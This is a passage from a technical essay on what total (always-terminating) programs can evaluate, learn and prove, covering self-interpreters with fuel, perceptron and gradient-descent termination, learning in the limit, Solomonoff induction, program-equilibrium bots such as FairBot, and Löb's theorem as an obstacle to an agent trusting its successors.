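Another kind of evaluator returns the code of a program's result. In Érdi's illustration with text, unquote turns "3 + 5" into 3 + 5, while this evaluator turns it into "8". Brown and Palsberg (2017) built one with typed codes in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, but their language is Turing-complete, so its programs can loop forever. For a total language with pairs, Verkleij found another trivial solution, which is to store the code of the result next to the code of the program. He concluded that either the definition is faulty or we learn little about a language by showing that it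 satisfies the definition.

Bauer also proved that the traditional impossibility result holds for System T when codes are plain numbers. Verkleij's version covers any total language that extends the simplest typed one, and any choice of codes, provided that all codes have the same type. Take any function f from numbers to numbers, and define

g(x) = f(u(x, x))

If n is the code of g, then u(n, n) = g(n) = f(u(n, n)). So f leaves the number u(n, n) unchanged. Every function in the language would therefore have to leave some number unchanged, but "add one" changes every number. The diagonal argument is the case where f is "add one".

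Verkleij, following Bauer, also shows that codes must be at least as complex as the programs they stand for. Here, a function that takes functions as inputs counts as more complex than one that takes numbers. So no single format can encode every program, even when the codes contain the answers.

### Interpreters that check their input

A robot that receives a file doesn't know in advance whether it contains a valid program. Ding and Zhang point out that practical interpreters have the same problem. GHCi, the interactive interpreter for Haskell, reads text, checks its types and prints an error message if the check fails. Ding and Zhang therefore ask for an F-omega interpreter that accepts the number that encodes any text. If the text is a well-typed program, the interpreter returns the code of its result. Otherwise, it returns a special error value.

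This brings the diagonal argument back. The type checker used to block u(x, x) because x needed two types at once, but now every code is a number and so is every input. A program can take a number x, join program x to the input x, and interpret the combined text. It can then decode the answer and add one. All of this is well typed whatever x happens to be, because the interpreter deals with any type errors internally. Running the program on its own code gives the old contradiction. (Ding and Zhang wrap the answer in a dummy function instead of adding one.)

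The argument needs a second program, which joins the two source texts. The paper treats this program as a natural companion to an interpreter, since it does little more than put the texts side by side, but leaves open whether a cleaner definition could avoid the need for it.

| Interpreter | Input | Output | Possible in a total language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Palsberg | typed code | the program | yes, in F-omega |
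| Bauer, with pairs | the program's number and its value | the value | yes, even in System T |
| Bauer, with plain numbers | the program's number | the value | no |
| Ding and Zhang | the number of any text | code of the result, or an error | no |

These results are consistent because they concern different inputs. In the first two rows, somebody outside the language has prepared the code, either by checking the program's type and inserting the markers or by running the program. No F-omega program can prepare every text this way. If "translate" turned the text of any function from numbers to numbers into typed code, then unquote(translate(c))(x) would be the evaluator u(c, x), which the diagonal argument rules out. A robot can therefore unquote programs that its developers prepared and installed, but it has no general way to prepare and unquote a file from a stranger.

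Turning functions into codes is less risky than turning codes into functions. *'Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis'* extends Martin-Löf type theory, the basis of Agda, with a principle that gives every function from numbers to numbers a concrete code in a Turing-complete language. The extended theory is still consistent, and all its programs still terminate.

### A self-interpreter with fuel

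An evaluator written in a total language can evaluate plain codes of programs if it also takes fuel, the cap on steps that McBride used for general recursion. Greg Brown (2024) wrote such an evaluator for System T in System T itself, in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*. His survey lists eleven earlier programs that take the code of a program in their own language and return the code of its result. All eleven are written in languages that allow endless loops.

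In Brown's (2025) slides for *A Fuelled Self-Reducer For System T*, a function called "step" goes through the program's syntax and simplifies whatever it can. It unrolls recursors by one round, and where a function is applied to an argument, it substitutes the argument into the function's body. The evaluator applies "step" once per unit of fuel. With one unit, for example, it turns the code of "double 3" into the code of "add two to (double 2)". With enough fuel it returns the code of 6, and extra fuel changes nothing.

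The evaluator is much harder to write in System T than to describe. System T has only numbers and functions, so Brown had to represent a program's syntax as a function that works like a computer's memory, with numbered entries that point to one another. He wrote a 75-kibibyte Idris program to generate the evaluator, which is 336 kibibytes in condensed form. He is now developing Primrose, a more readable language that translates into System T. Primrose has a type checker but no interpreter, partly because Idris's own termination requirement makes one harder to write. He is considering translating Primrose into Scheme, which has no such requirement.

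Brown's definition of a fuelled evaluator requires every amount of fuel above some threshold to give the right answer. Without this condition, a function that just returned its fuel would count as an evaluator, because some amount of fuel is always the code of the right answer.

Brown proved that no System T program can calculate, from a program's code, an amount of fuel that is enough to run it, even a generous overestimate. Suppose a System T program f always returned enough fuel, and let r be the fuelled evaluator. Then r(f(c), c) would evaluate every System T program c from its code alone, which Bauer proved impossible.

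For programs in general, no total function in any language can return enough fuel for every computation that finishes. All System T programs finish, so a Python program can always find how much fuel one needs by running it and counting the steps. System T is too weak to do this calculation for all its own programs.

Brown says it is an open problem whether any consistent language with dependent types, the family that includes Agda, Rocq and Lean, can compute the coded results of all its own programs. The diagonal argument rules out plain numeric codes, so a solution would need codes whose types contain more information about the program.

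### What the robot can run

A total agent can run any program in any language, including its own source code, for a stated number of steps, because carrying out one step of a program is a simple total function. If the program hasn't finished by then, the agent gets "no answer yet" and must act without the result.

This is a small loss for a robot with a deadline. A robot written in Python would also have to interrupt a long simulation before a collision, and having an unrestricted evaluator wouldn't help it decide how long to wait. The sender of a program can help by running it first and attaching the number of steps it took. The robot doesn't have to trust this number, because if it is too low, the run only returns "no answer yet".

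The robot can also do without fuel if the programs it receives are written in a weaker language than its own. McBride notes that for any total language we can construct a strictly larger total language that includes the first one's evaluator. Érdi lists earlier work that interprets System F in F-omega, a larger related language, and F-omega in an extended version of itself. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) describes a formally verified interpreter, inside Martin-Löf type theory, for a variant of System T.

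A robot written in Agda could therefore accept controllers written in System T and run each one to the end. The senders would lose little expressive power, because System T can express every function that is provably total in Peano arithmetic. But a robot limited to System T couldn't evaluate every Agda program in return, and an evaluator for all of Agda would need a language stronger than Agda.

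Fuel doesn't let a robot predict itself either. Suppose a robot receives a controller's code and simulates that controller for a million steps, with the controller's own code as input. The robot answers West if the simulation returns East, and East in every other case, including "no answer yet". If the robot receives its own code, the simulation can't return the answer the robot will give, because the robot never gives the answer that the simulation returns.

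If the simulation finished with East, the robot would answer West, and if it finished with anything else, the robot would answer East. Either way, the simulation would be wrong about the robot's own program. So the simulation can't finish within a million steps, and the robot answers East by default. The same reasoning applies to any other step budget, and to robots written in Python. A second robot with a large enough budget can simulate the first one to the end and correctly predict East.

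## What can a learner that always terminates learn?

Developers usually train a model for a fixed number of steps, and a loop like that passes any termination checker. In gradient descent, the standard method, each step computes the slope of the model's error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A program that takes 10,000 such steps and stops is structural recursion on the number 10,000, so it terminates whether or not the model performs well.

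Some training loops instead stop when the slope is close to zero. These need a proof that they terminate, as the stopping rule for value iteration did. Suppose we minimise x² by subtracting the full slope, 2x, at every step. Starting from 1, the program moves to −1, back to 1, and so on forever.

Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, proved that gradient descent stops if its steps are small enough. They assume the slope changes by at most L times the distance moved, and they divide the slope by L to get each step. Every step then lowers the error by at least the squared slope divided by 2L. Suppose L is 1, the error starts 1 above its minimum, and the program stops once the slope is at most 0.1. Until the program stops, each step lowers the error by more than 0.005, so it takes at most 200 steps. If the squared slope is also always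 at least 0.2 times the remaining error, which rules out flat regions away from the minimum, their bound drops to 51 steps. The program doesn't need to know the minimum error, because only the proof uses it.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, is a learning algorithm that may run forever. Suppose the delivery robot uses it to tell locked doors from unlocked ones. Each example is a list of sensor readings x with a label y, which is +1 for a locked door and −1 for an unlocked one. The program keeps a list of weights w, all zero at first. It multiplies each reading by its weight and adds up the results to get w·x, whose sign is its guess. If the sign is wrong or w·x is zero, the program adds y times x to w. It keeps going through the examples until it completes a pass without a mistake.

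If two doors both give the single reading 1, but only one is locked, the program never finishes. The locked door raises the weight from 0 to 1, the unlocked door lowers it back to 0, and the next pass does the same.

The program does finish if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some fixed weights classify every example correctly. Let u be such weights, scaled to length 1. The margin γ is the smallest value of y(u·x) over all the examples, and R is the length of the longest x. Together, γ and R bound the number of mistakes, k.

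1. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises u·w by at least γ. After k mistakes, u·w is at least kγ.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) plus the squared length of x. The first term is zero or negative, because the program made a mistake, and the second is at most R². After k mistakes, the squared length of w is at most kR².
3. Since u has length 1, u·w can't be greater than the length of w. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

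With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples there are. Every pass except the last contains a mistake, so 101 passes are enough. Bryant and colleagues turned this argument into a measure for Isabelle that equals the number of mistakes still allowed, plus one if the program has not yet completed a pass without a mistake. Their version also learns a constant term, so they count an extra reading of 1 in every example when they calculate the radius.

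A programmer can use the bound as a limit only if they know the margin, but they can also use it to test for a margin they choose. If the perceptron makes 101 passes over data of radius 1 and still makes mistakes on the last one, the data have no margin of 0.1 or more. A total program can therefore always return either working weights or a report that no weights separate the data by that margin.

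*Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) presents the first machine-checked proof that the perceptron converges, written in Coq (now Rocq). Its perceptron takes a number, called fuel, that limits how many passes it can make over the training data. The paper proves that, for any linearly separable data, the program always returns weights that separate the data if it is given enough fuel, and that any weights it returns are correct.

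To calculate enough fuel, they would first have had to determine whether the data were separable. A program can do this with geometry, but they hadn't written one. Instead, when they translated the perceptron into Haskell to run it, they gave it "free fuel", a number defined as its own successor, which never runs out. The Haskell program therefore runs forever if the data are not separable, while the Coq program terminates on all data.

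The right amount of fuel would have been hard to guess. Murphy and colleagues' perceptron needed four passes to separate one species of iris from two others in a set of 150 flowers. On 208 sonar readings from rocks and metal cylinders, it needed 275,227 passes, which took over two hours with exact fractions. A C++ program with rounded arithmetic took 49 seconds, but its weights misclassified two readings. Murphy and colleagues also verified a checker that tests a set of weights on these data in 0.3 seconds, so an agent could search with the fast program and accept only weights that pass the check.

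### Fitting a function in Agda

Regression means choosing a model's parameters so that its outputs match observed values. Waugh Ambridge (2024), in *Exact Real Search*, wrote regression programs in Agda that always finish, even when no parameter fits. The programs represent a real number as an endless sequence of the digits −1, 0 and 1. If a test reads only finitely many digits, the search has to try only finitely many beginnings of a sequence, as in Escardó's search through endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Agda accepts the search only if it is given the number of digits the test reads, so Waugh Ambridge requires the caller to supply that number with the test.

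In one example, the true function averages its input with 1/3 and the model averages its input with −p, so the correct value of p is −1/3. The program had to find p from the true function's values at only three points, −1, 0 and 1. At a precision of 10 digits, it returned −0.33301 after 14 seconds.

Waugh Ambridge then distorted the true function so that no value of p could match it closely. The program can search for a p that matches to a given precision, and if the p it returns fails the test, every other p fails too. It can also search for the best available p, which exists to any given precision. An unlimited perceptron in the same position would keep adjusting its weights forever.

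The programs are slow because they try so many beginnings. Finding the minimum of the function −x took 8 seconds at 10 digits of precision, 30 seconds at 11 and 117 seconds at 12.

### Learning without knowing when it is finished

Many learners run indefinitely. In 1967 E. Mark Gold defined a suitable criterion for their success, called identification in the limit. The learner receives one observation at a time and makes a guess after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, whether or not anyone knows when that point has come. Two years earlier, according to *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, Gold had introduced the idea of a computation that converges without ever halting.

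Suppose our robot has to learn the set of its customers' account numbers. There are finitely many customers, and each will place at least one order. After every order, the robot guesses that its customers are exactly the ones who have ordered so far. Once every customer has ordered, the guess is right forever, but the robot can't tell whether a new customer will order tomorrow.

This learner is codata, with the same form as the robot's controller:

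```
codata Learner  =  Observation → Guess × Learner

collect seen x  =  (seen with x added,  collect (seen with x added))
```

Each guess takes finitely many steps, and the guardedness rule accepts the definition for the same reason as the controller's.

A total learner can converge on the answer to a question that no program decides. To learn whether a program p halts, it runs p for one more step at each observation. It guesses "runs forever" until p halts, and "halts" from then on. It changes its guess at most once, and its final guess is correct for every p. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because if p runs forever, the learner never finds out that its guess is final.

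Requiring the computation of each guess to terminate doesn't reduce what a learner can identify in the limit. A total learner can imitate any successful learner written in Python. After n observations, it runs the Python learner for n steps on each beginning of the data and repeats the guess from the longest beginning on which the run finished. If no run has finished yet, it makes an arbitrary guess. The imitation lags behind, but the original finishes on every beginning if given enough steps, so both eventually settle on the same guess.

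Gold also found limits that apply to every learner. For example, no learner can identify every finite set of numbers and also the set of all numbers. If one could, we could show it 0 repeatedly until it guesses {0}, then 1 repeatedly until it guesses {0, 1}, and so on. It would eventually make each of these guesses because it can identify every finite set. But the data would then include every number, and the learner would never stop changing its guess.

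### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The imitation trick works because a late guess does no harm. An agent that must forecast the next event can't wait. Suppose the robot passes a door once a minute and wants to predict whether it will be open (1) or shut (0). A predictor P is a total function from the history so far to a forecast. For any P, we can define a sequence that always does the opposite:

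s(n) = 1 − P(s(0), ..., s(n − 1))

P is wrong about every symbol of this sequence, because each symbol is the opposite of P's forecast. If P forecasts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A slightly better predictor would predict the alternation, but it would be wrong about every symbol of its own opposite sequence.

If P can be written in a total language such as System T or Agda, so can s. To find s(n), we build the list of earlier symbols by recursion on n, calling P once for each. The language also contains a perfect predictor for s, which returns s(n) when given a history of n symbols. So no predictor in the language can learn every sequence in the language. The argument has the same form as the proof that a total language can't evaluate all its own programs.

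Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves a version of this for primitive recursive predictors, which are those that System T could express if its recursor produced only numbers. At each step, the sequence takes the symbol that is less likely according to an approximation of the predictor's probabilities. Leshem measures a predictor's loss by the probability it gives to the wrong symbol. This loss averages at least a quarter per step, and would average at least a half if the sequence could use the exact probabilities.

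### Learning every sequence from outside the language

A predictor written in a stronger total language can learn all the sequences that defeat the predictors in a weaker one. For example, an enumeration learner can learn every 0/1 sequence that System T can express. It uses a list of all the System T programs that produce such sequences, numbered from 0. At each step, it finds the first program that agrees with the whole history and predicts that program's next symbol. If program k produces the true sequence, the learner makes at most k mistakes, because each mistake eliminates a program before program k.

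The learner terminates at every step, since every program on the list terminates and the search can't go past k. It finishes even on a history that the true sequence could not produce, because for any finite history, some program outputs it and then continues with zeros. The learner can't be written in System T, since it needs an evaluator for all System T programs, but it can be written in Agda.

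When the list of hypotheses is finite, the halving learner makes far fewer mistakes than the enumeration learner. It computes the next symbol under every hypothesis that still agrees with the history and forecasts the majority answer. Each wrong forecast eliminates at least half of those hypotheses. If one of 1,024 hypotheses is correct, the halving learner makes at most ten mistakes, because ten halvings leave only the correct one. The enumeration learner could make 1,023. A halving learner for 1,024 particular System T programs can be written in System T, because it only has to call each of them. None of those programs produces the sequence that defeats this learner.

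Both methods fail if the data contain random errors, because a single error can eliminate the right hypothesis. Leshem's predictor keeps every hypothesis and gives more weight to those with lower losses. It adds them gradually to keep each step finite, so at step 1,000 it consults 45 forecasters. On any sequence, its average loss exceeds that of any given primitive recursive forecaster by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. After a million steps, for example, its total loss exceeds that of forecaster number 10 by at most about 5,400, or 0.0054 per step. Leshem notes that the method also works for predictors that are provably total in Peano arithmetic, which are the ones System T can express.

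How much a learner loses by staying inside the weaker language depends on where the data come from. Leshem constructed a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive forecaster does no better in the long run than tossing a coin, while a predictor outside that class has an average loss that shrinks to zero. But Leshem also proved that prediction by partial matching, a method based on text compression, is primitive recursive. Earlier work had shown that no computable predictor has a lower long-run error rate than this method on typical data from any computable source whose statistics stay the same over time and can be measured from a single long run. If a door's behavior follows such statistics, a robot predicting it loses nothing in the long run by using a primitive recursive predictor.

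Some predictors always answer, though there may be no available proof that they do. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, describes one that learns every sequence generated by a program of at most n bits, in a language with no termination requirement. The developer has to build in a number, h, the count of those programs that keep producing symbols forever. To forecast the next symbol, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols to reach that position. It then picks one whose output matches the history and predicts the symbol that program produced next.

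The predictor always stops waiting if h is right, but eventually waits forever if h is one too high. No program can calculate h from n, and for any fixed sound theory there is some n for which the theory can't prove that the predictor with the right h terminates. Legg also proved that any predictor able to learn all these sequences takes roughly n bits to describe, so a short program can't be a powerful general predictor.

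### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam used the opposite-sequence argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was developing a formal logic for learning from evidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reduces Putnam's objection to two conditions. A universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both, because if a method is computable, we can compute a sequence whose pattern it never detects by always choosing a next symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most a half.

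Putnam's argument therefore also applies to Python predictors that always return a forecast. Some of these beat every predictor written in System T, but none can learn every computable sequence.

An enumeration learner for all computable sequences fails because no program can list exactly the Python programs that halt on every input. If the learner tries every Python program instead, it may run one that matches the history so far but hangs on the next symbol. The learner then hangs too and makes no forecast.

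### Solomonoff induction, AIXItl and logical induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the forecasts of all computable predictors, giving each a starting weight and adjusting the weights as data arrive. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that such a mixture does almost as well as any predictor in it. If a predictor starts with weight 1/1,024, the mixture gives any sequence of data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the predictor gives it. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than the predictor's. The halving learner's limit of ten mistakes is also the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

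Solomonoff induction meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. In the version that Leonid Levin made rigorous, a program can compute better and better lower bounds on the probability of a sequence by running more programs for longer. But it can't compute how far the current bound is from the true value, so it can never stop and return a forecast of known accuracy. A total agent could stop after a set number of steps and use its current estimate. It would then be a computable predictor, and some sequence would defeat it however the programmer set the number of steps.

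Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture to an agent called AIXI, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward and is also uncomputable. His computable version, AIXItl, considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each program must also estimate its own future reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. Before every action, it runs each of these for up to t steps and follows the one with the highest estimate. All these loops have limits, so a termination checker would accept them. But with l set to 100, there could be about 10³⁰ programs to run before each action.

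Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7", and revises them every day. It treats the probabilities as market prices. The traders are polynomial-time programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The prices must prevent every trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the traders considered so far could together make almost no profit. Although this search has no obvious limit, it always ends because a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

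If a statement has a proof, its probability approaches 1, though nobody can say in general how soon. As in Gold's definition, the learner produces each guess in finite time but gives no signal when it has finished learning.

| Method | Computable? | Does each step finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration learner for System T | yes, in a stronger language | yes |
| Solomonoff induction | no, only approximations are | no |
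| AIXItl | yes | yes |
| Logical induction | yes | yes |

AIXItl and logical induction are computable, so we can construct problems that each of them fails. An environment could simulate AIXItl and reward only the actions that AIXItl doesn't take. For logical induction, we can write a statement for each day that is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below a half on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities of these statements approach a half, which means the algorithm learns to be unsure about them but never learns to predict them.

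## Can total agents reason about each other and about their successors?

An environment can defeat AIXItl by simulating it. If two agents have each other's source code, each can try to simulate the other, and then both simulations may run forever.

Researchers usually study such agents with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Caspar Oesterheld describes to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each player either defects, which earns that player $1, or cooperates, which earns the other player $3. Suppose two delivery companies' robots play it once. One company's earnings are:

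| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Its robot cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Its robot defects | $4 | $1 |

Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other robot does. Two robots that choose independently therefore both defect and earn $1 each, although both companies would prefer the $3 from mutual cooperation.

The outcome can change if each robot's program reads the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither company could earn more by submitting a different one. The oldest cooperative example dates from the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Comparing two finite texts always terminates, so CliqueBot is easy to write in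 a total language. But if one company's copy contains an extra space, both robots defect.

A less strict program would give the other program its own code as input, run that program, and copy the result. Two programs like this would call each other forever. They can't be written in a total language, because each would need an evaluator for that language, which the language can't express.

A step budget lets the programs terminate but doesn't make them cooperate safely. If both have the same budget, neither can finish simulating the other, so both get "no answer yet". If they then defect by default, both companies earn $1. If they cooperate by default, a rival can submit a program that wastes time until the budget runs out and then defects.

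### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it, instead of running that program. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. This outcome is hard to guess. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Most expected each FairBot to wait for the other, so that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

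The formula □P means "P is provable in Peano arithmetic", which is itself a statement of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P. The same holds for any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list.

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic proves this implication, □P → P, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

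The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. We construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". This uses the same trick as a program that prints its own source code.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "S is provable" is provable too, because arithmetic can check the proof of S. Together with S, this gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
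3. We assumed that if P is provable, then P. So if S is provable, then P.
4. Step 3 is the sentence S, so we have proved S.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives us P.

FairBot works only because it looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. As Oesterheld points out to Filan, the logic doesn't depend on which action is the good one. If we swapped the two actions in FairBot's code, it would defect whenever it found a proof that its opponent defects, and two copies would find that proof and defect.

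If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can cooperate with programs written differently from itself, even in another programming language. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it $4.

Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof uses a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against such a program only because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that the program cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, there would be one. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires the added axiom, since Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

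### Limiting the length of the proof

FairBot as defined so far is not a total program, because its search for a proof has no limit.

Critch's version considers only proofs of at most k characters, so a termination checker can accept it. It is less obvious that two copies still cooperate, because the proof they need is about a search through every proof of up to k characters and must itself fit within k characters.

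The proof fits within the limit k once k is large enough. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which yields one general proof that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds a few lines that must include k itself. When k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing it in binary takes 333 digits, far below the limit. The two programs can have different code and different limits, as long as both limits are above a certain threshold and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, with some extra proof length allowed for long opponents.

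Total agents can therefore cooperate in an exact program equilibrium, but the search is hopelessly slow if the program tries every text in turn. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ texts of up to 1,000 characters. The opponent may also be impossible to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network.

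A variant by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell looks for a much easier proof, that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against an exact copy, "it cooperates" and "its opponent cooperates" are the same statement, so the proof is immediate and doesn't need Löb's theorem.

### Cooperating with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation but had the program cooperate, with a small probability ε, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

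If ε is 0.05 and both companies submit this program, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, until one of them cooperates outright. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 programs on average. The chance that it contains more than 100 programs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. When the chain ends, all the earlier programs copy the last one's cooperation, so both robots cooperate.

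If either company switched to a program that always defects, its opponent would cooperate only 5% of the time. The company would then earn 0.05 × $4 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.15 on average instead of $3. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3.

A total language rejects Oesterheld's program as written, even though the program halts against itself with probability 1. Nothing shrinks from one call to the next, so no measure exists to prove termination. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, treats the program's random choices as an endless string of bits given as input. On some strings, no program in the chain ever cooperates outright, so the chain never ends. These strings have a combined probability of zero, but a termination proof must still cover them, just as it must cover every random simulation in Monte Carlo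 tree search. The program also needs an evaluator to run its opponent.

Cooper and colleagues' version comes closer to being total. They were trying to extend the method to three or more players, where each program has at least two others to simulate. With ε at 0.05 and three players, every simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the whole process might never end. Their programs instead draw a depth T at the start, which is the number of random draws before the first success. In the simplest case, two players share the same draws and follow this rule:

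```
fair 0       other  =  cooperate
fair (T + 1) other  =  copy what other does at depth T
```

This is structural recursion on T. A referee can supply the other program's action, just as McBride turned recursive calls into requests, so neither program needs an evaluator. The only remaining step that might never end is the draw, so we can stop after 100 draws and set T to 100 if none has succeeded.

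The cap slightly weakens the incentive to cooperate. Without it, a program can't tell from any value of T whether it is choosing a real action or running inside a simulation. With the cap, simulations only receive depths up to 99, so a program that receives 100 knows its action is real. It can safely defect in that case alone, which earns its company an extra $1 in 0.6% of games, or just over half a cent per game.

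Strictly speaking, cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium. If both robots would defect at depth 100, neither has a reason to cooperate at 99, and so on down to 0. The same problem arises in repeated games with a fixed last round. In practice, the developers can make the temptation to defect negligible by raising the cap. With a cap of 1,000, the chance of reaching it is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

Using a fixed starting depth would be a much worse mistake. If every game started at depth 100, a rival's program could defect at 100 and cooperate at every lower depth. The honest program would simulate the rival's program at depth 99, where it cooperates, and would cooperate too, so the rival would earn $4 every time.

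The companies don't have to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld proved that his original program cooperates with FairBot, with the variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell, and with a slightly modified PrudentBot.

### Löb's theorem as a fact about interpreters

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) translates the theorem into Agda, where a proof is a program. The type □X now contains the codes of programs of type X. A function of type □X → X takes such a code and returns the value that the program computes, so it is an interpreter for programs of type X. Löb's theorem becomes

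□(□X → X) → □X

By the theorem, we can construct the code of a program of type X from the code of an interpreter for type X. If the language had an interpreter for the empty type, which has no values, it would also have a program of that type, and therefore a proof of a false statement. So a consistent language in which the theorem holds can't contain an interpreter that works for every type.

The same step proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When X is the empty type, □X → X means that the language can't prove anything false, so a program of this type would prove the language's own consistency. F-omega has a self-interpreter because its typed codes have no separate syntax for types and so don't meet the theorem's conditions.

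The simplest formalisation takes 12 lines of Agda. It defines a tiny language with an operation called Löb, which takes the code f of an interpreter. The rule for evaluating it is

value(Löb f) = value(f) applied to the code "Löb f"

Agda accepts this as structural recursion, even though it looks circular, because the only recursive call is on f, which is a part of Löb f. The second "Löb f" is passed along as code, and nothing evaluates it at that point.

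The Agda version of FairBot returns a proposition instead of an action. The proposition is true exactly when FairBot cooperates, so constructing it requires no proof search. An agent that has to choose an action would still have to search for a proof, with a limit on the proof's length.

Löb's theorem closely resembles the fixed-point rule of guarded recursion, (▷A → A) → A, where ▷ means "later". *Löb's Theorem* notes that researchers have used the theorem as an induction rule for a "later" operator. In general, neither ▷A nor □A ("A is provable") implies A.

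Guarded recursion has a function from A to ▷A for every type A, because anything available now is still available later. The corresponding rule for provability, P → □P, fails because some true statements have no proof. As a result, the fixed-point rule works for any function from ▷A to A, but Löb's theorem needs a proof of □P → P, not just its truth. For example, if P is 0 = 1, then □P → P is true because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1, but P is false.

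### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem, which helps two FairBots cooperate, makes it harder for an agent to trust its replacement. Suppose the delivery robot accepts a new controller only with a proof, in some theory T, that the controller answers every observation. The robot can always finish checking the proof, and anyone who trusts T can trust the controller to answer every observation.

The developers run into a problem when they try to prove in T that the robot will always answer, whatever controllers it accepts in future. They need to show in T that if T proves a controller always answers, then it does. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular controller only if T already proves that the controller always answers. So T can't prove it for every controller, since some of them loop forever. The limit on self-interpreters has the same source, because a robot that could run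 every controller accepted by T would be an evaluator for all the programs that T proves total.

This problem would arise even if every controller the robot needed had a short termination proof. It is therefore separate from the problem of good controllers being rejected because nobody can prove they terminate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the general problem in 2013, for agents that act only when they can prove the action meets some criterion. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that keep its important properties, those successors do the same, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that whatever a successor concludes will be true. Failure to obtain this proof is called the Löbian obstacle.

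The parent usually can't predict its successor's future actions, so it can't avoid the problem by checking each one. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe it would try to win. A parent must likewise reason about all the actions its successor might take, without knowing which it will take.

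One repair is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ add the axiom that if T₀ proves a program halts on all inputs, then it does. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and T₃ about T₂. Developers can use T₃ to verify a robot that accepts any controller verified in T₂. That controller can accept successors verified in T₁, and those can accept successors verified in T₀. The chain stops there because a controller verified in T₀ has no weaker theory in the series to use for its own successors. The starting theory therefore limits the number of generations.

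Even the last controller in the chain can compute anything that System T can. But each generation loses some of its ability to approve successors, so this matters most for a system meant to keep redesigning itself.

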